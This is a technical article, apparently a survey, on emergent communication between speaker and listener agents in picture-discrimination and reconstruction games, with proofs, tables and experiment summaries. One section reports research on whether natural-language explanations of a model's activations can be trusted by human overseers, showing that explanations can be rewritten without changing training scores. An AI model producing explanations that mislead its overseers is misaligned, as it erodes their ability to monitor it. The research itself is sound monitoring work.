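With only one distractor, the listener needs a single bit of information to choose between its two pictures. The speaker sees both pictures, so it can work out that bit by comparing them. The listener can easily act on a comparison because it converts the symbol into a vector, calculates the dot product of that vector with each picture's vector, and favours the picture with the higher result. Each symbol therefore works as an instruction to choose whichever picture lies further in some direction. Two symbols with opposite directions, "more" and "less", would be enough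 to win every round in which both agents rank the pictures the same way.

When both agents see the same photographs, they can use any scale they like, including one that means nothing to a person. With different photographs, the scale has to put the two concepts in the same order for both agents. Suppose that scores on the scale follow a normal distribution, and let r be the share of their variance that lies between concepts, with the rest lying between photographs of one concept. The agents then agree on the order with probability

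½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

This is 50 per cent when r is 0, 67 per cent when r is 0.5, and 83 per cent when r is about 0.86. Showing the speaker and listener different photographs therefore favours scales on which beavers reliably differ from bayonets, but it does not favour a symbol for "beaver" over a symbol for "the one with more of this property". The reward in this game requires agents to ignore details peculiar to one photograph, which they can do without naming a category.

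*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) offers some support for this account. It reports that the information in trained agents' messages tends to fall towards the minimum the listener needs. The tendency can't be strict, because the informed speakers of Lazaridou and colleagues used between 10 and 58 symbols where two could have been enough.

If having only one distractor matters, adding more should help, because "more" and "less" can pick out only the two extremes of a larger set. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, retrained the informed speaker with 127 distractors, showing both agents identical photographs. The agents chose correctly in 31 per cent of rounds with new photographs, but were at chance (0.8 per cent) with noise. The comparison does not isolate the effect of adding distractors, because Dessì and colleagues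 also used a different vision network and made their noise from random pixels.

Adding more distractors does not always solve the problem. In another experiment by Dessì and colleagues, the speaker saw only the target, and both agents started with untrained vision networks. After the agents trained on identical photographs, the listener still picked the right noise picture out of 128 in 43 per cent of rounds. The speaker could not compare the target with the distractors, so it must have been describing low-level details of the target. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, liken such codes to hashing, in which a computer reduces a file to a short code that identifies it without describing its contents. Accuracy on noise fell to chance when Dessì and colleagues altered each agent's copy of the photographs separately. It also fell to chance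 in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023), where the two agents had different vision networks.

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift with DINOv2, a more recent vision network, and a speaker that saw only the target. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

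(1 − RSA of speaker and listener) + (1 − RSA of speaker and input) + (1 − RSA of listener and input)

The penalty kept both agents' representations from drifting far from the input without reducing their success, and it raised topographic similarity. But the agents still did better than chance on noise, so success on noise is a separate problem from drift.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested their agents on pairs of pictures whose captions use the same words in different arrangements, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Telling these apart by their content requires saying how the objects are related. The agents did about as well on them as on random noise, and the penalty did not improve their performance.

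## A proof that a picture-choosing game can be won with arbitrary messages

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents could play their game with random noise in place of pictures. Either something went wrong in training, or the game itself allows codes unrelated to what a picture shows. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved that a standard discrimination game does allow such codes, because a speaker can earn the highest possible reward while grouping items under messages arbitrarily. The speaker can't do this in a reconstruction game that penalises the listener by the distance between its reconstruction and the target.

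In the standard game, the speaker sees only the target, and the listener sees it among random distractors. Researchers still use plain versions of this game, as in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025). Because the speaker doesn't see the distractors, the proofs don't cover agents that compare two pictures and send "more" or "less", as Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents may have done.

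### Semantic consistency

With more items than messages, some items have to share a message. In human languages, things that share a description usually have something in common, and Ben Zion and colleagues turn this into a minimum requirement for meaningful communication. Pick an item at random, then pick another from those that get the same message. The code is semantically consistent if two such items are closer together, on average, than two items picked independently. With X for a random item and M for its message, the condition is

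average over messages m of Var[X | M = m] < Var[X]

Each item is a list of numbers, and Var is the average squared distance from the mean item. The left side is therefore the spread that remains among the items once the listener knows the message.

This condition is weak because the left side can never exceed the right, and the two are equal only if the items behind every message have the same mean. Even a code that assigns messages to a finite set of pictures at random will almost always pass, so it is more informative to measure how much a code improves on a random assignment. A code can also pass without reusable parts. If every item has its own message, no spread remains, whatever the messages look like, so Code A and Code B both pass.

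### The best speaker in a discrimination game

To find the best speaker, Ben Zion and colleagues first work out the best listener for any given speaker, with no limit on what that listener can compute. This listener uses the speaker's message for every item to rule out the candidates that would have got a different message, then divides its probability equally among the rest. If K distractors share the target's message, the target gets a probability of 1/(1 + K). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is log(1 + K).

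Let P(m) be the share of items that get message m. Each distractor then has a probability P(m) of sharing the target's message. With d candidates there are d − 1 distractors, so K follows a binomial distribution and the average loss is

L = Σ P(m) · E[ log(1 + Binomial(d − 1, P(m))) ]

With a single distractor, K is 1 with probability P(m) and 0 otherwise, which leaves

L = log 2 · Σ P(m)²

The sum is the probability that two random items share a message. Neither formula depends on which items they are. Only the frequencies of the messages matter, and equal frequencies are best. For one distractor and n messages, this follows from the identity

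Σ P(m)² = 1/n + Σ (P(m) − 1/n)²

which is smallest when every P(m) equals 1/n. Ben Zion and colleagues prove the same for any number of distractors.

Suppose the items are eight photographs, two each of cats, dogs, cars and cups, and the speaker uses each of four messages for two photographs. A random distractor, which may be the target photograph itself, shares the target's message in a quarter of the rounds. In those rounds the listener has to guess and is wrong half the time, so its accuracy is

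1 − ½ × ¼ = 87.5 per cent

The speaker could use one message for each kind of thing, or one message for a cat and a cup and another for a dog and a car. There are 2,520 ways to assign two photographs to each message, and all of them give a success rate of 87.5 per cent. Only 24 of them give each of the four kinds its own message. A speaker with one message for all four animals, one for both cars and one for each cup would succeed only 83 per cent of the time, although its messages make more sense than most of the 2,520.

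The proof explains why the reward did not stop agents from developing codes that also work for noise, but not why training led to those codes. A speaker could memorise an arbitrary message for each of eight photographs, but agents that succeed with new photographs or with noise must follow some rule that applies to pictures they have never seen.

### The best speaker in a reconstruction game

In the reconstruction game that Ben Zion and colleagues analyse, the listener produces an item of its own, and the loss is the squared distance between that item and the target. The listener's best response to a message is the mean of all the items that get it. The average loss is then

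L = Σ P(m) · Var[X | M = m]

This is the left side of the condition for semantic consistency, so an optimal speaker makes that side as small as possible. If the speaker can produce at least one semantically consistent code, every optimal code is semantically consistent.

The same formula is the objective of k-means clustering, a common method for dividing data points into k groups. The method alternates between putting each point in the group with the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its group. If the agents took turns learning perfectly, the speaker would assign the points to groups and the listener would move the centres.

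One of the proofs includes an example in which a speaker has six messages for the whole numbers from −6 to 6, excluding zero. The speaker uses one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on. This code is optimal for discrimination, with 92 per cent accuracy against one distractor. But the two numbers behind each message average zero, so in the reconstruction game the best listener always answers 0, and its average squared error is 15.2. If the speaker instead pairs neighbours, such as 1 with 2 and −3 with −4, discrimination accuracy is still 92 per cent and the reconstruction error falls to 0.25.

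The example also shows a weakness in the definition. Pairing each number with its negative isn't arbitrary, because each message then stands for an absolute value. The code fails the definition only because the definition equates closeness with similarity of meaning, which Ben Zion and colleagues list among the limitations of their work.

Pixel similarity can be a misleading measure of how alike two pictures are. A red circle on the left of a picture shares hardly any coloured pixels with the same circle on the right, but shares most of them with a red square in the same place on the left. When the loss compares pixels, a speaker with few messages would probably do better to report an object's position than its shape, but position would be the wrong choice if the listener saw the object somewhere else.

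The advantage of reconstruction also depends on how the game scores near misses. In the version Rita and colleagues analysed, the score depends only on the probability the listener gives to the exact target. The best speaker then maximises the mutual information between items and messages, and the distance between items again doesn't matter.

When there are enough messages to give each item its own, any one-to-one code brings the loss to zero in both versions. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses a reconstruction game with far more messages than the game needs, and relies on iterated learning to favour a compositional code.

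### Distractors from other classes and new members of the same class

Ben Zion and colleagues also analyse games in which the items belong to classes. In one of these games, the distractor never comes from the target's class. With a single distractor and equally common classes, the best speaker minimises

Σ P(m)² − Σ P(m, y)²

where P(m, y) is the share of items that belong to class y and get message m. The subtraction leaves out pairs of items from the same class, which the listener never has to tell apart. The speaker can therefore gain by using one message for several members of a class. The reverse is true if the distractor always comes from the target's own class. The speaker then does best to give members of the same class different messages, and those messages reveal little about the class.

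In the game closest to the one with different photographs, the target isn't among the candidates. The listener sees one randomly chosen member of each class and has to pick the one from the target's class. Which members it sees doesn't depend on which member the speaker saw, so a message can help only by revealing the class. The best listener gives each class y the probability P(y | m), and the average loss is the conditional entropy H(Y | M), the uncertainty about the class that remains after reading the message. Since the speaker can't change H(Y), it minimises this loss by maximising the mutual information between class and message:

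I(Y; M) = H(Y) − H(Y | M)

The table applies these results to the eight photographs, assuming the best possible listener.

| What the listener sees | One message per kind | Four messages, each for two different kinds | One message per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target and a random distractor | 87.5% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| The target and a distractor of another kind | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |
| The target and the other photograph of its kind | 50% | 100% | 100% |
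| A randomly chosen photograph of each kind | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the last game, details that distinguish one cat from another don't help the agents win. When messages are scarce, including these details uses capacity that the speaker needs to convey the class. The code in the middle column carries two bits, but only one is about the class. When messages are plentiful, the details do no harm, and a speaker with a separate message for every photograph also wins every round. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will leave such details out.

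*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* suggests that speakers usually send little more information than the task requires. In one of its experiments, the speaker saw a picture of two handwritten digits, and the listener had to name the pair's class from between 2 and 100 possible classes. This required one bit for 2 classes and 6.6 bits for 100. The speaker had 1,024 symbols, enough for ten bits, but in successful runs its messages tended to carry only slightly more than the required amount.

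### Why different views leave the form of the code open

Mutual information depends on which items share a message, not on what the messages look like, so it stays the same if the speaker swaps its messages among the classes. Any one-to-one code for the classes leaves no uncertainty about the class and is therefore optimal. This conclusion follows from Ben Zion and colleagues' result, though they do not apply the result to compositionality.

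In the four-object world, this makes all 24 one-to-one codes, including Code A and Code B, equally good when the two agents see an object in different places. The different views give the agents a reason to leave out accidental details such as position, but not to build messages from reusable parts, at least when the listener is perfect and every class appears in training.

### Experiments with shapes and handwritten digits

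Ben Zion and colleagues tested their comparison of reconstruction and discrimination on two sets of pictures, but they did not test the game with different members of a class. Each picture in the Shapes set showed one object in one of eight shapes and seven colours, with random position, rotation, size and distortion. The other pictures came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from an alphabet of ten, giving 10,000 possible messages, and the discrimination games had 40 distractors.

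Before the agents played, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a vector and reconstructs the picture from it. They froze the network and built its parts into the agents. To measure how well agents from the reconstruction game could discriminate between pictures, they counted the candidate closest to the listener's reconstruction as its choice.

The table gives averages over five runs for Shapes and three for digits. The spread within messages estimates the left side of the condition for semantic consistency. The last column gives the spread after the researchers shuffled the pictures among the messages.

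| Pictures and training game | Different messages used | Correct among 41 candidates | Topographic similarity | Spread within messages | Spread after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 307 | 32% | 0.34 | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes, discrimination | 252 | 62% | 0.09 | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| Digits, reconstruction | 2,524 | 88% | 0.37 | 372 | 1,030 |
| Digits, discrimination | 402 | 79% | 0.36 | 1,226 | 1,785 |
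| Digits, discrimination from other digits only | 287 | 87% | 0.27 | 1,382 | 1,822 |

On Shapes, the agents trained to discriminate were almost twice as accurate at discrimination as those trained to reconstruct, but their topographic similarity was much lower. The spread within messages was 48 per cent below the shuffled level for reconstruction and 18 per cent below it for discrimination. Reconstruction therefore led to more consistent codes, as the theory predicts. But the discrimination codes were not arbitrary, even though arbitrary codes could have earned just as much reward.

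The researchers' distance measure probably favoured reconstruction, because it compared pictures by the vectors of the autoencoder, which was trained to reconstruct pictures. Those vectors presumably reflect position and size as well as colour and shape. Discrimination scored higher than reconstruction on the two disentanglement measures, which covered only colour and shape, with 0.19 against 0.04 for positional disentanglement and 0.32 against 0.11 for the bag-of-symbols version. These scores varied a lot between runs, and a code can score well on both measures while leaving out an attribute. Still, the scores make it hard to conclude from topographic similarity alone that reconstruction produces more compositional messages. For digits, topographic similarity was almost the same in the two games.

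The digits also show that grouping similar pictures is different from naming categories. Ben Zion and colleagues calculated the share of pictures that showed the most common digit for their message. This share improved most over shuffled assignments when all the distractors were other digits, as the theory predicts. Yet the same game had the lowest topographic similarity and the smallest reduction in spread. The messages from the reconstruction game also identified the digit almost perfectly, but each covered only about two pictures, which makes a high share easier to reach.

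### Unused messages and imperfect listeners

In theory, the best speaker in a discrimination game uses all its messages equally often, but the agents playing that game did not match this prediction. With 10,000 messages, equal use would have produced about 860 different messages for the 896 Shapes pictures in the test and about 4,200 for the 5,440 digits. They used 252 and 402, fewer than the agents in the reconstruction game.

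Ben Zion and colleagues leave this gap for future work. Trained agents tend to send little more information than they need, which may partly explain the gap, since a few hundred messages are nearly enough for 41 candidates. If the speaker had used only 252 messages, but equally often, a perfect listener would have been right 92 per cent of the time on Shapes. The agents were right 62 per cent of the time, so most of their errors came from something other than having too few messages, such as uneven use of the messages or mistakes by the listener.

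The proofs apply to the best possible agents, but Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have limited abilities and that training through discrete messages may not reach the optimum. When the listener is imperfect, the co-adaptation loss that Rita and colleagues identified also rewards the speaker for being easy to interpret.

The listener's design may matter too. The listener usually compares a vector for the message with a vector for each candidate picture. To play perfectly with an arbitrary code, this listener would have to give very different pictures the same vector and some similar pictures very different vectors. Ben Zion and colleagues suggest that a listener unable to do this might lead the speaker towards a consistent code, even in a discrimination game.

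One proved result does cover listeners with limited abilities. It concerns a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which requires items with similar messages, not just identical ones, to be closer together than random pairs. In a reconstruction game, the best speaker's code has this property if the listener meets two conditions. Its answers must change only gradually as the message changes, and its error on any item must be at most a quarter of the average error from giving the best single answer for every item. In a discrimination game, the property isn't guaranteed even if the listener meets corresponding conditions.

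This property is closer to what topographic similarity measures, but the experiments gave it little support. The researchers restricted the agents to five groups of messages, so that only messages in the same group could be similar. On Shapes, the spread within these groups was only 4 per cent below the random level for reconstruction and 3 per cent below it for discrimination. On digits, it was 7 per cent below for reconstruction and 9 per cent below for discrimination.

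### A reconstruction game played in English

Denamganaï (2026) proves a related limit on reconstruction games in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, though the paper does not cite this analysis. A natural language autoencoder plays such a game with two models adapted from copies of a language model. The speaker reads an activation, a vector of numbers from inside the original model, and writes a short explanation in English. The listener rebuilds the vector from the explanation. Their developers judge them by how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. Denamganaï asks whether a person overseeing the original model could rely on the explanations.

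Let S be the speaker and R the listener. Suppose a rule σ replaces every possible explanation with a different one, without ever using the same replacement twice, and the listener reverses the rule before it rebuilds the vector. Then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ S) = R ∘ S

The rebuilt vectors are the same, so every reconstruction score is too. But anyone who reads the new explanations as ordinary English will find different claims in them.

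This adds to the result of Ben Zion and colleagues. A distance-based reconstruction game rewards a speaker for grouping similar items, but it doesn't determine which message each group gets. Code B is Code A with its messages swapped between groups, so both codes get the same reconstruction score.

Private conventions become a problem when an outsider has to use them. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to coordinate even though, on average, they interpreted the signals differently about half the time. When a third agent joined, the group did not return to optimal behaviour.

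Denamganaï tested explanations of activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 96 conversations. Another language model, acting as a judge, read each explanation and tried to pick the true description of the conversation from a list. Scores were scaled so that 0 per cent matched the judge's performance with an unrelated explanation and 100 per cent was perfect. The explanations scored 73 per cent when the false descriptions came from other conversations, but only 12 per cent when they were copies of the true one with one or two claims changed. A judge that read the conversation itself scored almost 100 per cent.

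Private conventions do not seem to explain this failure. A listener trained with a different speaker, for another language model, was at least as good as Qwen's own listener at using Qwen's explanations to tell true descriptions from false ones. The training objective is a more likely cause. In the formula for the best reconstruction speaker, the penalty for giving two items the same message grows with the squared distance between them. Natural language autoencoders use a different measure of distance, but their penalty for ignoring a small difference between two activations should also be small, even if the difference corresponds to an important fact. Denamganaï conjectures a similar explanation and suggests also training on a discrimination game with closely matched false descriptions.

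## The same object moved, relit or cropped between the two views

An experimenter can show the speaker and the listener different views of the same object, rather than two different dogs or two different cars. The speaker might see a red box on the left of its picture and the listener the same box on the right, or a program might crop and recolour one photograph in two ways. The experimenter then doesn't need category labels to decide which pictures belong together. Denamganaï and Walker call such games object-focused, because the agents have to agree about an object rather than a particular picture of it.

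### Deciding whether two pictures show the same object

Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, used objects in eight colours and five shapes, with 100 pictures of each of the 40 combinations. The object's position varied, which also changed its apparent size and orientation. The speaker and listener each saw a picture, and the listener had to decide from the speaker's message whether both showed the same object. Even when they did, the two pictures were seldom identical.

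The agents learned by the obverter method, which John Batali had used in 1998 to simulate the origins of grammar. Each agent reads and writes messages with the same network. To describe a picture, the speaker tries each of the five symbols, reads the result as if it were the listener, and keeps the symbol that makes it most confident that the message fits the picture. It adds symbols until its confidence passes 95 per cent or the message reaches 20 symbols. Only the listener learns from the round, so training needs no gradient through the message. The agents then swap roles. The method assumes that both agents read messages in much the same way, so they need the same design and the same task.

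In early experiments, the agents communicated only colour. If the objects in a round are random, a listener that knows the colour of the speaker's object answers correctly for 36 of the 40 objects it might see itself. It goes wrong only for the four with the right colour and the wrong shape. Accuracy duly got stuck at 90 to 92 per cent. (The rounds presumably included extra matching pairs, since otherwise a listener that always answered "different" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.)

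Choi and colleagues then set the proportion of each kind of pair. The two objects were the same in 25 per cent of pairs, differed only in colour in 30 per cent, and differed only in shape in 20 per cent. The remaining pairs were random. Agents that communicated only colour would win only 77.5 per cent of these rounds, and the agents began to communicate shape as well.

Even when their views differed, the agents at first described individual pictures. By round 6,940 they were right 93 per cent of the time, but they used 40 to 80 different messages for each object, and the two agents' messages for it did not overlap. Agents can still win with such a code because a listener can learn many messages for one object. By round 16,760, they were right 98 per cent of the time, each object had between one and four messages, and the agents mostly used the same ones.

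The later code had recognisable parts. A red box was aaaac, a red cylinder aaac, a red sphere aac, a red capsule ac and a red ellipsoid just c, with e sometimes replacing the final c. The number of a's gave the shape and the ending gave the colour. But blue, white, cyan and magenta objects used b's instead of a's, and the number for each shape was different. Because the way a shape was expressed depended on the colour, the parts were reusable, but less freely than those of Code A. Some messages were also ambiguous, such as the one used for both a blue box and a cyan cylinder.

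### Five objects the agents had never seen

Choi and colleagues trained another pair of agents without five of the 40 objects and then tested them on those five. In the first two columns of the table, one agent saw the withheld object and the other saw each of the 40 objects in turn. In the last column, both saw the withheld object. The bottom two rows show what two crude strategies would score.

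| Withheld object | Speaker sees it | Listener sees it | Both see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Red sphere | 92% | 91% | 80% |
| White cylinder | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Grey capsule | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Yellow ellipsoid | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| *Colour-only code* | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| *Always answering "different"* | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

The agents averaged 93, 93 and 94 per cent, not much better than they could have done using colour alone. Most of the pairs in the first two columns don't match and are easy to reject.

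The messages themselves are better evidence. For four of the five withheld objects, the speaker combined a beginning and an ending that it also used for familiar objects. But Choi and colleagues had to allow for rules such as deleting symbols from the beginning of a message, and flexible rules make a pattern easier to find. They also point out that agents could pass a zero-shot test with an odd description, such as "blue, not square, not triangle" for a blue circle.

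The experiment had no version in which both agents always saw identical pictures, so we can't tell how much the different views contributed to the structure. The agents also had a very small alphabet, used one network for both reading and writing, and played with pairs chosen to make shape matter.

A later study makes the connection between structure and generalisation look weaker. Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2023), in *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations*, rebuilt the set of pictures with five shapes, five colours and ten viewpoints, and withheld two colours for each shape. They did not control the mix of pairs. Compositionality scores correlated positively with zero-shot accuracy at some points in training and negatively at others. Even when listeners were given a ready-made language with a separate position for each attribute, they still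 had to learn to interpret the pictures, and they did worse on withheld combinations than on familiar ones.

Denamganaï and colleagues also proposed a version of positional disentanglement that catches colour-only codes. The original measure asks of each position how clearly it favours one attribute. Theirs asks of each attribute how clearly it belongs to one position:

average over attributes k of [ I(best position ; vₖ) − I(second-best position ; vₖ) ] ÷ H(vₖ)

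An attribute omitted from the messages now contributes zero. Code A still scores 1 and Code B 0.5, but the code that used aa for red and bb for blue falls from 1 to 0. It loses points for omitting shape and for giving the colour twice. The second penalty is a drawback, because a language can spell one attribute with two symbols and still be compositional.

### Moving the object

Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, compared different views with identical ones. Each small picture showed one object in one of three shapes, three colours and two sizes, placed in one cell of a three-by-three grid, which gives 162 combinations. The listener chose among the target and three distractors, and messages could have up to ten symbols from an alphabet of 25.

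In the baseline game, both agents saw the same picture of the target. In a second game, the listener's target had the same shape, colour and size but was in a different cell. In a third, the two agents' pictures of the target differed only in brightness. In a fourth, the pictures were identical again, but some shapes were more common than others and each shape had its own typical colours. The researchers ran each game three times and averaged the results. Before each game, they trained a visual network by having agents play that version once, so the agents' vision was already adapted to it.

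To find out what the messages conveyed, they trained a separate network to predict the attributes of the speaker's picture from each message. These are its accuracies.

| Game | Shape | Colour | Size | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pictures | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Object moved | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Brightness changed | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
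| Identical pictures, uneven frequencies | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| *Chance* | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the speaker and listener saw identical pictures, the speaker reliably reported where the object was but often failed to convey its shape. When the object moved between the views, the messages always gave its colour and size but contained no information about its row or column.

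The rules of the game explain much of this. Suppose the messages divide the pictures into n equally common groups. A perfect listener has to guess only when some distractors fall into the target's group, and with three distractors its accuracy is

n/4 × [ 1 − (1 − 1/n)⁴ ]

If position counts, conveying everything gives 162 groups and leaving out shape gives 54. If position doesn't count, the numbers are 18 and 6.

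| What the messages convey | Identical pictures | Object moved |
|---|---|---|
| Every usable attribute | 99% | 92% |
| Every usable attribute except shape | 97% | 78% |
| Position only | 85% | 25% |

Using shape raises accuracy by about two percentage points for agents who can also use position, and by about 14 for agents who can't. A speaker in the baseline game therefore has little reason to learn to tell a square from a circle. The actual agents were right 99 per cent of the time with identical pictures and 91 per cent when the object moved. The 91 per cent is almost as high as the game allows, because in some rounds a distractor has the same shape, colour and size as the target.

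The speaker still used more messages than it needed. It produced about 29 different ones in a batch of 128 pictures, although the game had only 18 objects that the listener could tell apart. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues suggest that the agents may still have treated location as relevant. Position might have influenced which of several messages the speaker chose for an object, but if so, the reading network could not recover position from them.

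The decoding results measure what information the messages carry, not whether they have reusable parts. The reading network receives the whole message, so it could learn to name the colour and shape perfectly from either Code A or Code B.

### Higher topographic similarity, lower accuracy on new objects

To test whether messages had reusable parts, Rodríguez Luna and colleagues retrained the agents without red triangles, blue squares and green circles, then tested them with only those objects as targets. They also repeated every game with an extra training penalty that made messages shorter and less varied. The topographic similarity values in the table come from the games without this penalty.

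| Game | Topographic similarity | Accuracy on new objects | Accuracy on new objects, with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pictures | 0.31 | 60% | 40% |
| Object moved | 0.38 | 33% | 36% |
| Brightness changed | 0.35 | 71% | 33% |
| Identical pictures, uneven frequencies | 0.28 | 46% | 52% |

Moving the object raised topographic similarity from 0.31 to 0.38 but lowered accuracy on new objects from 60 to 33 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues conclude from the metrics that pressures of this kind make the languages more compositional, but the drop in accuracy when the object was moved suggests the opposite.

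Part of the drop comes from the test, because agents can't identify a new object by its position if it moves between the two views, and have to describe the object itself. In the baseline game, an agent that has never seen a red triangle can still say that it is in the top left corner. A pair that communicated only position would be right 85 per cent of the time, whatever the object was. The baseline agents' 60 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether they could combine "red" with "triangle".

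That can't be the whole explanation, because reusable words for colour and size alone would have given the agents a score of about 78 per cent on new objects, and they did far worse. Either the speaker's messages for a red triangle did not reliably convey even "red", or the listener could not match a familiar message to an unfamiliar picture, but the experiment does not show which.

A more likely cause of the failure is the small number of combinations the agents had to learn. Excluding the withheld objects, the game with moved objects had only 12 combinations of shape, colour and size, and each colour appeared with just two shapes. The baseline agents had to distinguish 108 combinations because position also counted. A pair of networks can easily memorise 12 names, and Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents generalise only after seeing each value in many combinations. If so, moving the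 object might not hurt generalisation in a world with many more shapes and colours.

The rise in topographic similarity is small. It is also hard to interpret, because the two games reward different distinctions and even a perfectly regular code might score differently in each.

Each game had three runs and the spread is not reported, so even the larger differences are uncertain. The length penalty also reverses some of them. For example, changing the brightness gave the best accuracy on new objects without the penalty and the worst with it. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues say they do not yet understand this interaction.

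### Changing the brightness

The brightness game was meant to imitate colour constancy, the ability to recognise an object's colour in different light. Each picture of the target had a brightness between 0.2 and 0.8 on the researchers' scale, and the two agents' pictures differed by at least 0.2. The researchers expected this difference to make the agents attend more to stable properties of the object.

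Changing the brightness between the two views hardly affected what the messages conveyed. The reading network identified colour 82 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent in the baseline, and shape 54 per cent, against 56. It identified row and column 100 per cent of the time. The change made absolute brightness a poor thing to communicate, but the object was still in the same cell for both agents, so they kept relying mainly on position.

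The speaker did become more consistent. By the researchers' measure, it used an average of about 2.2 different symbols for the same object, down from 4.2. This fits the idea that small differences in pixel values had affected the baseline speaker's wording, and that the change in brightness discouraged this.

In the game with uneven frequencies, the messages conveyed shape much better than the baseline's, even though both agents saw identical pictures. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because when each shape has typical colours, a network that can read the colour from a message can often guess the shape.

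### Photographs and image hashing

An experimenter using drawings of single objects has a list of their attributes and can check each one. Photographs come with no such list and contain many more details for agents to exploit. Mihai and Hare worried that even with 127 distractors, agents could win every round by hashing scattered pixel values.

They measured this through the listener's mistakes. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cars and dogs, and the speaker sent up to five symbols. The listener scored all 128 candidates, which ranked them from best match to worst. On average, 13.7 candidates belonged to the target's class, including the target. If the message is a pure hash, the other members of the class are scattered through the ranking and the average rank for the class is about 60. If the message captures the class completely,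 its members take the top places and their average rank is 7.35.

Mihai and Hare then made the views differ in several ways. They tried both a visual network trained from scratch during the game and a frozen one pretrained to classify labelled photographs. The figures are averages over seven runs.

| Difference between the views | Accuracy, learned from scratch | Class rank, learned from scratch | Accuracy, pretrained on labels | Class rank, pretrained on labels |
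|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 57.1 | 90% | 46.3 |
| Noise in the speaker's picture | 94% | 57.3 | 89% | 46.4 |
| Speaker's picture rotated | 92% | 55.8 | 80% | 42.9 |
| Noise and rotation | 90% | 55.8 | 76% | 42.9 |
| Both pictures cropped and recoloured independently | 72% | 42.4 | 48% | 38.1 |

For agents that learned from scratch, noise had no effect on the class rank, and rotation had very little. Independent cropping and recolouring lowered the rank from 57 to 42, slightly better than the pretrained network's rank with identical pictures, but also cut accuracy from 94 to 72 per cent.

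Noise and rotation changed only the speaker's picture, and the listener always saw the original. Mihai and Hare suggest that the speaker could learn to undo the change, for instance by turning the picture upright, and then send the same hash as before. In the last condition, both pictures change independently and neither agent has information about how the other's picture was changed, so no fixed correction will work.

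Even the agents that did best on this measure sent messages that carried much more than the class. A message that gave only the class would let the listener pick the right photograph about 7 per cent of the time, but these agents succeeded 72 per cent of the time. The extra information could be something a person would mention, such as a car's viewing angle, or it could be a hash that survives cropping. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that they can't tell which.

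Mihai and Hare also got this improvement without relying on different views. In another version, they kept the noise and rotation but gave the speaker a second task, which was to work out how far its picture had been turned. The class rank fell to 42.9, with the same 72 per cent accuracy. Combining this task with independent cropping and recolouring lowered the rank to 37.2, but accuracy fell to 53 per cent.

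### The link to contrastive learning

Mihai and Hare took their cropping and recolouring from SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues published in 2020 for training visual networks without labels. It belongs to a family of methods called contrastive learning. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph, and a network turns every copy into a vector. Training pulls together the vectors of two copies of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs. If a is the vector of one copy and b that of its partner, the loss is essentially

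−log [ exp( cos(a, b)/τ ) ÷ Σ exp( cos(a, bₖ)/τ ) ]

where the sum runs over the partner and the copies of other photographs, and the constant τ controls how strongly the loss punishes near misses.

This is effectively a discrimination game. One copy serves as the speaker's picture, and the network has to find the other copy among distractors. If we replace a with a vector that the listener computes from the speaker's message, we get the loss that Dessì and colleagues used in their game. The main difference is that SimCLR compares long vectors of numbers directly, whereas a speaker has to compress its picture into discrete symbols. SimCLR also uses the same network for both copies, while the agents usually have one each.

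In contrastive learning the alterations are essential, because a network could match two identical copies by any detail and would not need to learn useful features. Experiments by Dessì and colleagues suggest that referential games need altered copies too, even though the limited channel already prevents the speaker from sending every pixel.

In one game, the agents began with untrained visual networks. The speaker saw one of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048, which the listener used to pick out the photograph from 128 candidates. The agents trained either on identical copies of each photograph or on copies that a program had cropped, recoloured and blurred separately for each agent.

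| Test | Trained on identical photographs | Trained on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs, unaltered | 91.2% | 81.5% |
| New photographs of unfamiliar categories, unaltered | 90.8% | 72.0% |
| New photographs, altered separately for each agent | 1.9% | 65.6% |
| Match between symbols and ImageNet categories (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of categories that share a symbol (0 to 1) | 0.08 | 0.18 |

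The agents trained on identical photographs are more accurate until their views differ, when their accuracy drops from 91.2 to 1.9 per cent (chance is 0.8). Their symbols conveyed almost nothing that survives cropping, recolouring or blurring. These were also the agents that could play the game with random noise.

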